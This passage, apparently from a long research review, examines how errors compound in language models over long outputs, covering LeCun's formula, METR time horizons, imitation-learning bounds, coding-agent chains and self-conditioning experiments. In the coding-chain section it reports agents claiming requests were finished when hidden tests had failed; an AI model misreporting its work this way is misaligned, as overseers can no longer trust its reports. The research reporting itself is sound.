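P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non, the error rate on all others, approaches zero as the context grows. Take a text of 1,000 tokens with 50 key tokens, an error rate of 1 percent on those and no errors elsewhere. It is correct 61 percent of the time, whereas a 1 percent rate on every token would give 0.004 percent.

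Most of this improvement comes from counting fewer tokens as risky. If 5 percent of tokens are key tokens at every length, the decline is still exponential, with a half-life of about 1,400 tokens instead of 69. The decline is slower than exponential only if k grows more slowly than the text, as Arbuzov and Dong assume. That seems plausible for an essay with a fixed subject, since extra sentences add few new decisions. It is less plausible for an agent, whose longer tasks usually contain more decisions.

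A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), re-examines the experiments that critics cite most often as evidence that performance declines steeply with length. It attributes the decline mainly to the structure of the tasks, such as the number of facts a model has to combine, and much less to the number of tokens. This weakens the argument that length itself is the problem, but performance can still decline on tasks with many dependent parts.

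#### Are errors independent?

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". The chain rule holds for any model, so he can derive a decline in the probability of an error-free answer without that assumption. But because tasks differ in difficulty, he needs it to estimate the speed of the decline from an average error rate.

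Suppose a model never errs on the easy half of its tasks and errs at 2 percent of steps on the hard half, for an average error rate of 1 percent. After 100 steps, it is still free of errors on all the easy tasks and 13 percent of the hard ones, or 57 percent of all tasks. A uniform error rate of 1 percent would predict only 37 percent. The success rate also falls more slowly as the number of steps grows, because the tasks still free of errors are increasingly the easy ones.

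Fridman asked whether a model might return to the truth because true statements are common in its training data. LeCun said no. He argued that although fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80 percent of the questions people ask, the set of possible prompts is so large that training covers almost none of it. This argument is about unfamiliar prompts and would also apply to one-word answers, so it gives no reason to think that errors multiply with length.

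#### Is an error permanent?

Whether a model can recover depends partly on what counts as leaving the tree of correct answers. If it means making a mistake that no later text can repair, then errors are permanent by definition, as the formula assumes. But e is then the rate of unrepairable mistakes, which can be much lower than the rate of mistakes that people count. A model that writes a wrong digit, checks the sum and corrects the digit has made a mistake without leaving the tree. If e is instead the rate of all mistakes, then (1 − e)ⁿ is the chance that a text contains no mistakes, but few readers need a text to be free of mistakes.

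*contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, relies on the same distinction and argues that a model can revise a wrong answer in the middle of its reasoning. A commenter there adds that a text can be unlike the training data without being incoherent or false, and that the probability of almost any long sequence shrinks with length.

Miranda proposes an experiment in which a language model writes proofs or code and can go back when a checking program finds an invalid step. The experiment would test whether success falls with length as LeCun's formula predicts, or whether a formula with a fixed chance of recovery at each step fits better. Miranda reports no results.

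### What happened to the horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures models' time horizons on real tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In the January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. Sinha and colleagues quote an earlier METR estimate of seven months for the doubling time.

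METR cautions that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) corrected an error that had raised the values of recent models by up to a fifth, and the January figures above predate the correction. METR also notes that a time horizon does not measure how long a model can run, and that a 50 percent success rate is too low for many uses.

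The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270. If longer tasks contain proportionally more steps, then under the constant-rate formula the rate of fatal errors per step fell by the same factor in three years. LeCun's formula allows this, because he granted that training can lower e, but his practical conclusion has held up much worse. An exponential decline does little harm if the half-life keeps doubling, and the formula doesn't limit how small e can become.

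The measurements do not show which of his assumptions failed. METR tests agents that run programs and read the results, so the horizons may have grown because models make errors less often or because they notice and fix more of them.

### Bounds from imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied the effects of mistakes before the debate about language models. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates a task and a learner learns to choose the same action as the expert in each situation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains only on situations that the expert reached. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with text, where the expert is the human author and the situation is the text so far.

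In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) bounded how much worse than the expert such a learner can be. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice in a situation the expert would reach. Over T steps, the learner's extra cost is at most T²ε.

1. The chance that the learner has left the expert's path by step t is at most tε.
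2. Off the path the training data say nothing, so in the worst case every step costs 1.
3. Adding the chances for all steps gives ε × (1 + 2 + … + T), which is about T²ε/2 for a long task and never more than T²ε.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011) added a bound that grows only in proportion to T. If an expert who took over after any single mistake could recover at an extra cost of at most u, then the learner's extra cost is at most u × T × ε. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and the paper describes a training procedure, DAgger, for keeping it low. In the notation of exposure bias, the quadratic bound starts from errors on human contexts, D(t), whereas the linear bound starts from errors on the model's own contexts, M(t).

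The table below shows the two cases with an error rate of 1 percent. In the middle column, the first error makes every later step wrong, and in the last column, the model recovers at the next step after an error.

| Steps | Expected wrong steps, first error permanent | Expected wrong steps, each error recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

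The number of wrong steps in the middle column nearly quadruples from 10 steps to 20, which matches the quadratic growth in the bound. This growth cannot continue, because the number of wrong steps cannot exceed the length of the run. By 1,000 steps the model has almost always failed early, and the number of wrong steps rises by about one per step.

Whether a mistake is permanent depends on both the task and the model. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't undo the deletion, however capable it is. An agent that misreads a date format could fix the mistake at any time, but may not if it has never learned to check its own earlier statements.

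Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, extend the quadratic bound to conversations. They consider a chatbot trained on fixed records of earlier dialogues, in which someone else produced the previous turns. In their example, a maths tutor makes a small logical error, and the student's confused reply leads to a conversation that the records do not contain and that the tutor was not trained to recover from. They also prove a quadratic bound for training with a simulated user. If the simulator differs slightly from real people at each turn, the error in the chatbot's predicted quality can grow with the square of the number of turns.

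Wang and colleagues conclude that errors in such training "compound quadratically", but the theorem proves only an upper limit on the damage. That limit also holds for a chatbot that recovers from each error at once, whose damage grows in proportion to the length of its output.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss that language models use, and count how many complete demonstrations the learner needs. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner uses one network for every step, and that this network is able to represent the expert's behaviour. The extra cost is then at most proportional to

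R × C / n

where R is the largest total cost of a run, C measures how many different behaviours the learner has to choose between, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length T does not appear. For a task that a grader simply passes or fails, R is 1, and the bound is the same for long and short tasks. If every step has its own cost, R equals T and the bound grows linearly.

This is compatible with the older result because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so in their setting the error rate per step falls roughly as 1/T. Substituting c/T for ε turns T²ε into cT.

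The improvement depends on demonstrations as long as the task. If an agent learns from short examples and then works for hundreds of steps, training has already fixed its error rate, so the earlier calculation still applies. The result also assumes that the network can represent the expert's behavior, which is a strong assumption for a model of human writing.

### When errors persist for a while

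Real models fall between instant recovery and permanent failure. Suppose that a step is wrong with probability 0.01 after a correct step and with probability r after a wrong one. Let w be the share of wrong steps in a long run. In the long run as many steps have to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so

0.01 × (1 − w) = (1 − r) × w

and therefore w = 0.01 / (1.01 − r).

| Error rate after an error, r | Average length of a run of errors | Long-run share of wrong steps | Expected wrong steps in the first 100 |
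|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.07 | 1.1 | 1.06% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0% | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.1% | 8.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50% | 29 |
| 1 | no end | 100% | 37 |

In the second row, an error makes an error on the next step seven times as likely, but this barely changes the total number of errors because 93 percent of errors are still followed by a correct step. The increase becomes large only when r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.07 to 0.9 multiplies the share of wrong steps by more than eight, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than five again. Estimating the effect on a long run therefore requires the error rate after an error and how long the effect lasts, not just the finding that errors double or triple the error rate.

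The models in all six rows behave identically until their first error, so each has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without one, whatever the value of r. An experimenter who stopped each run at its first error would get the same curve for a model that recovers at once as for one that never recovers.

### Chains of coding requests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured both the first failure and what follows it in coding agents. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, with each request asking for a change that the developers had once made. An agent carries out the requests in order, each time starting from the code it has already changed. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results. Each request opens a new conversation, so a mistake can affect later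 requests only through the code.

Averaged over ten models, the project passed every hidden test at the end of 51 percent of chains. In 39 percent of chains, the agent also completed all 20 requests along the way without breaking an earlier test.

A constant failure rate per request fits the second figure well. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta calculated the probability that a chain with no failures so far fails at its next request, pooled over all 20 positions. This probability was about 3 percent for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 6 percent for the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8. Multiplying the chances of success over 20 requests gave a share of chains with no failures 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points above the measured share for every model.

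The agreement at request 20 is a weak test of whether the error rate is constant, because an average rate almost guarantees a good fit at the end of the chain, even if the rate changes along the way. The earlier positions are a better test. The constant-rate figures below are calculated from the pooled rate.

| Requests so far | Opus 5.5, clean chains | Opus 5.5, constant rate | GPT-6 Astra, clean chains | GPT-6 Astra, constant rate |
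|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 87% | 84% | 79% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% | 67% | 62% |
| 15 | 66% | 65% | 51% | 49% |
| 20 | 56% | 57% | 36% | 39% |

The rate of first failure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 3.3 percent in the first five requests to 6.7 percent in the last five. A constant rate describes most of the models fairly well, but not exactly.

The failures were far from independent. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected if the positions were unrelated. If every chain were equally hard, with a 51 percent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on more than 99 percent of chains. The actual figure was 71 percent. Some requests are much harder than others, which an average rate does not show.

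#### After the first failure

The constant rate was measured only on chains with no mistakes so far, so it doesn't cover what happens after one. Cuadron and Gupta therefore let agents continue after a request they had wrongly reported as finished, and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. They also had three of the models attempt the same next requests on the developers' correct code, because the requests that follow a failure might be harder than average.

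| Model | Next request fails after verified work | Next request fails after an unnoticed mistake | The same requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Comparing only the first two columns would overstate the harm for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, because about half of their increase, or slightly less, comes from harder requests. The remaining 8.7-point gap for Fable 5 could still be due to chance. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, harder requests explain none of the increase.

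With failure rates of 4.3 percent after a success and 28.5 percent after a failure, the two-rate formula predicts that GPT-6 Astra would fail only 5.7 percent of requests in the long run. But the formula uses only the outcome of the previous step, while a fault in the code stays until someone repairs it, and only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed ever passed again. In the runs that continued after a mistake, GPT-6 Astra failed 8 percent of new requests when the code had no open fault, 16 percent with one, 40 percent with three and 84 percent with five or more. Cuadron and Gupta treat this rise as descriptive, since code with many faults comes from late requests and runs that were already going badly.

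Clearing the conversation after a mistake did not help. For three models, the researchers compared an agent that continued in the same conversation with one that started a new conversation on the same faulty code. Starting a new conversation changed the failure rate of the next request by +4.1, +0.4 and −1.2 points. The harm therefore came from the faulty code, and it would remain even if a model were unaffected by its own earlier messages.

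A message saying only that verification had failed, followed by one chance to repair the work, did help. Five models fixed between 29 and 45 percent of their mistakes. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3 to 12 percent of the time, about as often as after verified work. After a failed repair, it failed 23 to 31 percent of the time. Sending the message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent on average. Because the message arrives only after a failure, the whole gain comes from what happens after the first one. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test by 3 to 9 points.

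## Self-conditioning: the test with corrected and corrupted histories

In Cuadron and Gupta's coding chains, unnoticed mistakes caused harm through the faulty code, and clearing the conversation did not help. Testing whether a record of errors is harmful by itself requires a task in which the mistakes exist only in the text the model reads. Sinha and colleagues designed such a task in 2025, in the same paper as the horizon formula, and called the effect they observed self-conditioning.

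### The running-sum task

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sends one word. The model has to look up the word's number, add it to the running sum, which starts at 0, and reply with only the new sum.

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate planning (deciding what to do next) from execution (doing it). An agent booking a flight plans when it decides which details to check for each option, and executes when it combines what it finds. The running-sum task provides the plan in the user's words and the knowledge in the dictionary, so any failure is one of execution.

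They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, using 100 runs for each. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, cost limited them to 20 to 50 runs. The dictionary numbers changed from run to run, but each run used the same numbers for every model.

Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the sum correctly in a given turn, whether or not the previous sum was right. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake in any turn so far. The three turns below use words and numbers from the paper's sample prompt, but the error of 10 in the second turn is invented.

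| Turn | Word | Number | True sum | Sum in the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 (injected error) |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | the model's reply |

If the model replies 3, it has correctly added −64 to 67, so turn 3 counts as correct even though the true sum is −7. If it replies −7, it has given the true sum, but turn accuracy counts the turn as wrong because the step from 67 to −7 is −74. Task accuracy counts the run as a failure from turn 2 onwards in both cases.

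All the models except the two with 4 billion parameters got the first turn right in every run. Task accuracy then fell quickly, and even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50 percent within 15 turns. Turn accuracy declined as the runs went on. If it had been constant, a drop that fast would mean a turn accuracy of no more than about 95.5 percent.

Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given each number and had to keep a running sum, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Some mistakes were formatting errors. Qwen3-8B, for example, often wrote the whole calculation in the space for the answer, which counted as a mistake.

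### Separating length from errors

Turn accuracy could decline because the context gets longer or because it fills with the model's own errors, and in an ordinary run both happen together. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues filled the earlier turns with artificial replies in the usual format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

Let A₁ be the accuracy in the first turn, and A(e) the accuracy at turn 100 after a history in which a share e of the replies is wrong. A(0) is then the accuracy after a corrected history, in which every earlier reply is right. The design gives two differences:

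loss from length = A₁ − A(0)

loss from errors = A(0) − A(e)

Suppose a model scores 100 percent in the first turn. At turn 100, it scores 92 percent after a corrected history and 70 percent after a history with a quarter of the replies wrong. It has lost 8 points to length and another 22 to errors. Length cannot explain the 22 points because both histories have the same number of turns.

Part of the loss from length, A₁ − A(0), comes from harder arithmetic rather than from the longer history. In the first turn the model adds a number to 0, so it only has to look the number up. By turn 100 the sum is typically several hundred above or below zero, so the addition is harder. This does not affect the loss from errors, since the calculation at turn 100 is about equally hard after either history.

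### Results by model size

With a corrected history, turn accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, but the drop was smaller for larger models. The three largest, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, remained nearly perfect. As the share of errors injected into the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for these three models.

Sinha and colleagues go further in a figure caption, writing that larger model size increases self-conditioning. The experiment supports this claim less well. A model that scores 98 percent after a corrected history can lose far more points than one that scores 40 percent, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean greater sensitivity. The small number of runs also limits comparisons between the largest models. With 20 runs, a measured accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, compared with 8 points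 for 100 runs. The steady fall in accuracy across many error rates is better evidence than the size of any single gap.

An injected history can also contain many more errors than a model would make by itself, so the drop at high error rates overstates what happens in an ordinary run. Suppose the model's error rate rises in a straight line with the share e of errors in its history, from a to a + b. In a long run without any injection, the share settles where the model makes errors as often as its history contains them:

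e = a + b × e, so e = a / (1 − b)

With a at 2 percent and b at 0.5, a history made up entirely of errors would raise the error rate from 2 to 52 percent, but an ordinary run would settle at only 4 percent. With b at 0.9, an ordinary run would settle at 20 percent. The effect on ordinary runs depends mostly on how fast accuracy falls when the history contains only a few errors.

### Why a record of errors might cause more

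Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to training, much of which rewards a model for predicting the most likely next token. The likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors. They compare the effect to findings that a model's persona can drift during a long conversation, in this case towards a persona that makes mistakes.

To see how this could work, suppose that 99 percent of running-sum transcripts come from careful writers, who get 1 percent of lines wrong, and the rest from careless writers, who get 30 percent wrong. A predictor reads ten lines and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which kind of writer produced them.

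| Wrong lines among the ten | Probability that the writer is careless | Expected error rate on the next line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 36% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 96% | 29% |

The predictor can add perfectly well. It expects more errors only because the text suggests a careless writer.

This cannot be the whole explanation. A wrong sum could be any of hundreds of numbers, so the right sum would remain by far the most probable reply even if the predictor gave errors a total probability of 29 percent. Sinha and colleagues also sampled at low temperatures, 0.6 and 0.7, so a model that only gave errors in general a higher probability would rarely make one. The decline in ordinary runs also appeared at a temperature of 0, where the model must have ranked a wrong token first. A history of errors may weaken the calculation itself or make particular wrong numbers more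 probable, but the running-sum results don't show which.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. When the history contained only final answers, the Gemma3 models stopped writing these steps after a few turns, even though their instructions still asked for them, so Sinha and colleagues had to keep the earlier steps in the context.

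This made it harder to inject errors. Changing only the final answer leaves correct steps above a wrong result, so the experiment would partly test how a model handles a contradiction. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) suggests how strong that effect can be. It took 147 arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model had solved correctly, kept the model's steps, and added a wrong answer at the end. The model then gave the wrong answer 69 percent of the time.

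Sinha and colleagues instead used a program to generate flawed steps, and the Gemma3 models still made more errors as the share of errors in the history rose. They are cautious about this result because a flawed chain can contain a wrong lookup, a wrong addition or both, and they did not control the mixture.

By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed about the same at turn 100 whatever the share of injected errors, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Alternatively, the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work on each turn more independently of what came before. They also report that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier turns. That cannot be literally true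 of the sum, because the model needs the old total to compute the new one. Adding up all the words again after an injected error would give the true total, which turn accuracy counts as wrong. Since the measured accuracy stayed high, the models presumably started from the last stated sum.

The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Neither does the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, because the model family, the training and the content of the history all change together. A single addition may also have been so easy for the reasoning models that they had little room to make errors. In their NeurIPS abstract, Sinha and colleagues wrote more cautiously that recent reasoning models "self-condition less", and later experiments on other tasks found reasoning models that do follow earlier mistakes.

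Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words per turn that a model could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed with only two words. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed about 200, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and OpenAI's GPT-5 more than 1,000. If GPT-5 never repaired a mistake, its error rate can't have been much above 0.02 percent per step.

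### Testing the inference

The experimenters, not the model, introduced the injected errors. This is an advantage because a model's own mistakes tend to come at difficult points, and the difficulty may also cause the next mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the running-sum experiment as the closest to an intervention among several studies of rising error rates, and notes that task difficulty may partly explain the rise in the others.

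Injected errors may differ from natural ones. A model usually errs by getting a digit wrong or repeating an earlier sum, while an experimenter can insert any number. Sinha and colleagues report the share of injected errors but not their size, and they did not vary the errors' position in the history. They also did not test whether the same wrong sums would do as much harm if the text attributed them to someone else. The "self" in self-conditioning therefore refers to how the history is formatted, and the experiment does not show that authorship itself has an effect.

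*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. More than 75 percent of their wrong choices repeated a wrong answer already in the context, which came either from the user or from the model's own earlier turns. Models could repeat wrong answers that they would have been unlikely to choose without the context. This suggests that an error need not be natural, or come from the model, to have an effect. However, these models could copy wrong answers to the same question they were answering. In the running-sum task each turn has a new answer, so copying an old reply would almost always be a mistake, even if that reply was right when it was given. Copying alone therefore does not explain why a history with errors does more harm than a corrected one.

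Another objection is that turn accuracy is measured from the last stated sum, even after an injected error has made that sum wrong. The prompt asks for the sum of all turns, so a model that noticed the error and restored the true sum would be marked wrong. This objection is weak for the models without reasoning, because they couldn't reliably add even two numbers from the dictionary within one turn and could hardly have recalculated a total from a hundred.

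The choice of measure matters in this test. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, write a counter that went up by one at every step, then replaced one of its values with the true value plus 10. The model carried the offset forward in all 20 runs. Every later line was therefore wrong when scored against the true count. By turn accuracy, the later lines were correct because the model still added one each time, so the error persisted without making new errors more likely.

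The task is also artificial. Its history consists of 99 nearly identical exercises, whereas an agent's actions vary much more. The exercises work almost like a set of examples, and wrong examples may teach a model to answer wrongly. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that their results describe particular trained models and might change with training on the task. They also judged that between a fifth and a half of the failures in three collections of real agent runs looked similar to self-conditioning, but they had no controlled test for those runs. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises a related objection, that self-conditioning has been shown only on injected histories with no environment. Correcting an agent's history might remove an error from the text but leave the file it damaged still broken.

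The injected histories contained errors that were not flagged. A tool usually returns an error message when a call fails, and a model might respond differently to a mistake flagged in the context. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their previous sum, the results were mixed, but keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped.

### Related experiments from 2026

Serval's counting experiment was part of the closest follow-up to the running-sum study. Qwen3-8B worked through a ledger of 400 records, 20 times on each of two machines, with its own replies kept in the history. For each record, it either wrote a counter, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token, or reported that it had already seen the code.

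The results only partly resemble the decline on the running-sum task. The counter had no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. On one machine, the rate of errors in the code or the sum stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent per step, although Serval could not rule out a moderate rise. Serval attributes the difference to the work in each step, since the running-sum task combines a lookup with a two-digit addition to a total the model has to carry.

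Errors in recognising repeated codes did increase, from 0.19 percent of steps before step 200 to 1.1 percent afterwards. To see whether earlier errors were responsible, Serval counted only steps with an error-free history. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine, and similarly on the other. These error counts are small, and the later steps were harder because repeats from more than a hundred steps back appeared only late in the run. Still, the result shows that a rising error rate is not by itself evidence of self-conditioning.

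Other experiments compared a model's own replies with some alternative, without varying the errors in them. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, split each of 48 arithmetic problems over several turns and either kept the models' earlier replies in the context or left them out. Keeping them lowered the success rate of GPT-4o-mini from 90 to 69 percent and that of Mistral-7B from 35 to 6 percent. Llama 4 Scout's drop from 96 to 85 percent could be due to chance. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information in the last turn, when it had everything it needed, much as the Gemma3 models kept to the format of their earlier replies. This kind of harm can occur without an arithmetic error in the context.

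In a longer test, Şenol had three models track quantities such as budgets and stocks over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 percent within twenty turns, though the difficulty stayed constant. Accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher when a correct summary of the current state replaced the history. The summary is short, contains none of the model's replies and supplies the right state, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

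*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found a similar gap across 17 models. On questions that required tracking a changing state, the models averaged 61.3 with their own replies in the history, 75.4 with a complete history supplied to them, and 75.1 with only the user's messages. The gap remained when models used reasoning. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 61.3 with its own replies and 80.5 with the supplied history. Here too, a model's own replies may differ from the supplied ones in more than their errors.

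Error rates after an error are easier to measure but harder to interpret. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that 8.9 percent of reasoning steps after a wrong step contained a state-tracking error, compared with 3.1 percent after a correct one. These errors arose naturally, so harder problems could account for some of the difference. Even if the earlier errors caused all of it, the two-rate formula shows that they would raise the long-run share of wrong steps only from 3.1 to 3.3 percent, provided the effect lasts only one step.

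*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found mixed results for chains of tool calls. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B showed a clear loss from propagated errors in chains of six calls. It showed no apparent loss in chains of four, but six of its seven errors there were on the last call, so they had no later calls to affect. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps, so its ordinary runs provide no evidence of how it behaves after an error.

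Agents respond to feedback in different ways. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), by contrast, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. The agents may have learned from the earlier recovery, but some types of error are also easier to fix, and an agent that fixed one of those would probably fix the next one anyway.

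## Reasoning models shown a wrong attempt

In the running-sum experiment of Sinha and colleagues, wrong replies in the history barely affected the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. But each turn set a new sum. People also use reasoning models to retry a problem with the failed attempt still in the context, which gives the model an argument for a wrong answer to the same question.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models for contextual drag, the tendency of a failed attempt in the context to pull the new answer towards similar errors. They used eight sets of problems: the 2024 and 2025 editions of two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), two multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, a test of reasoning about code, and an arithmetic puzzle (the Game of 24).

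For each set, Cheng and colleagues picked the three open-weight models that did best without help and used wrong solutions from these "anchor models" as drafts. Every tested model then answered each problem 16 times without a draft, 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two. When there was a draft, they told the model to check it step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake, state whether the draft was correct, and write a complete solution that could reuse any sound ideas. The drafts contained only the written solutions, with the preceding reasoning removed.

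The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten AIME 2024 problems for six of the models.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 98.75 | 98.75 | 95.00 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 88.75 | 88.13 | 86.25 |
| Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 83.75 | 67.50 | 63.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 66.25 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 65.00 | 41.25 | 30.00 |
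| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 51.88 | 17.50 | 21.25 |

With one wrong draft, GPT-5 gave one fewer correct answer out of 160. It lost more, about 6 points, on the 2025 edition of each competition. Most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on the competition problems, and some lost far more on other tasks. Nemotron-32B's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell from 67 percent to 33 percent with one wrong draft and to 20 percent with two. Extra attempts did not make up for the loss. GPT-OSS-20B's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in five tries fell from 83 percent without a draft to 40 percent with one.

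### How much of the drop comes from the draft

A problem counted only if the anchor models had answered it correctly at least twice and wrongly at least twice. This left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and 569 of the 2,629 general-knowledge questions. The filter removes problems that the anchor models almost always solve, for which there are few wrong drafts to show. It also removes problems they almost never solve, where a draft cannot lower the score much.

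Without a draft, GPT-OSS-20B solved 73 percent of the full AIME 2024 set and 52 percent of the selected problems. If wrong drafts did no harm on the other 20 problems, its 34-point loss on the selected problems would average about 11 points over the whole test. By the same calculation, its 36-point loss on general knowledge would be about 8 points. The larger figures are relevant when deciding whether to let a model retry a hard problem with its draft in view, but they overstate the effect on average performance.

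The instruction to check the draft also matters. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that still allowed the model to correct the draft but did not ask for a step-by-step check. GPT-OSS-20B then scored 41.25 percent on the AIME 2024 problems instead of 17.50. Across the four competition sets, its loss from one wrong draft shrank from 27–38 points to 5–16. Much of its loss on these problems, the most dramatic result in the table, therefore comes from combining a wrong draft with an instruction to check it. On the Game of 24 and the general-knowledge questions, removing the instruction made little difference to this model, and its losses stayed above 30 points. On the science questions, the instruction helped Nemotron-32B, which scored 49 percent with it and 39 percent without it.

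A third possible cause is the presence of extra text, whatever it says. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before unrelated problems. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the full set of science questions fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent, and its reasoning shrank from about 10,800 tokens to 3,700. Gemini 3 Flash's score stayed the same, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

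The shorter reasoning seems to come mainly from fewer checks. After the Shakespeare passage, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12 percent sooner, but its reasoning from then on was 36 percent shorter. Rodionov and colleagues also cut the last 64 tokens from some reasoning texts and had the model rewrite the ending. It ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21 percent of the time without the extra text and 46 percent of the time with 16,000 tokens of it.

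A draft is usually much shorter than that, but it may still make a model check less. Cheng and colleagues mainly compared a wrong draft with no draft, which cannot separate the effect of reduced checking from the influence of the wrong argument. Their tests with several drafts are more informative. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy by a large margin, which irrelevant text would not do, so the models must have used what the drafts contained.

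### Measuring the resemblance in the Game of 24

The Game of 24 shows more directly that models follow a draft. A player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each exactly once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree with a number at the end of each branch and an operation at each point where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation.

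Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the draft contains the wrong solution in the first row.

| Attempt | Result | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (8 × 6) ÷ (4 + 2) | 8 | 0 |
| (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2) | 24 | 1 |
| ((2 × 6) + 4) + 8 | 24 | 5 |

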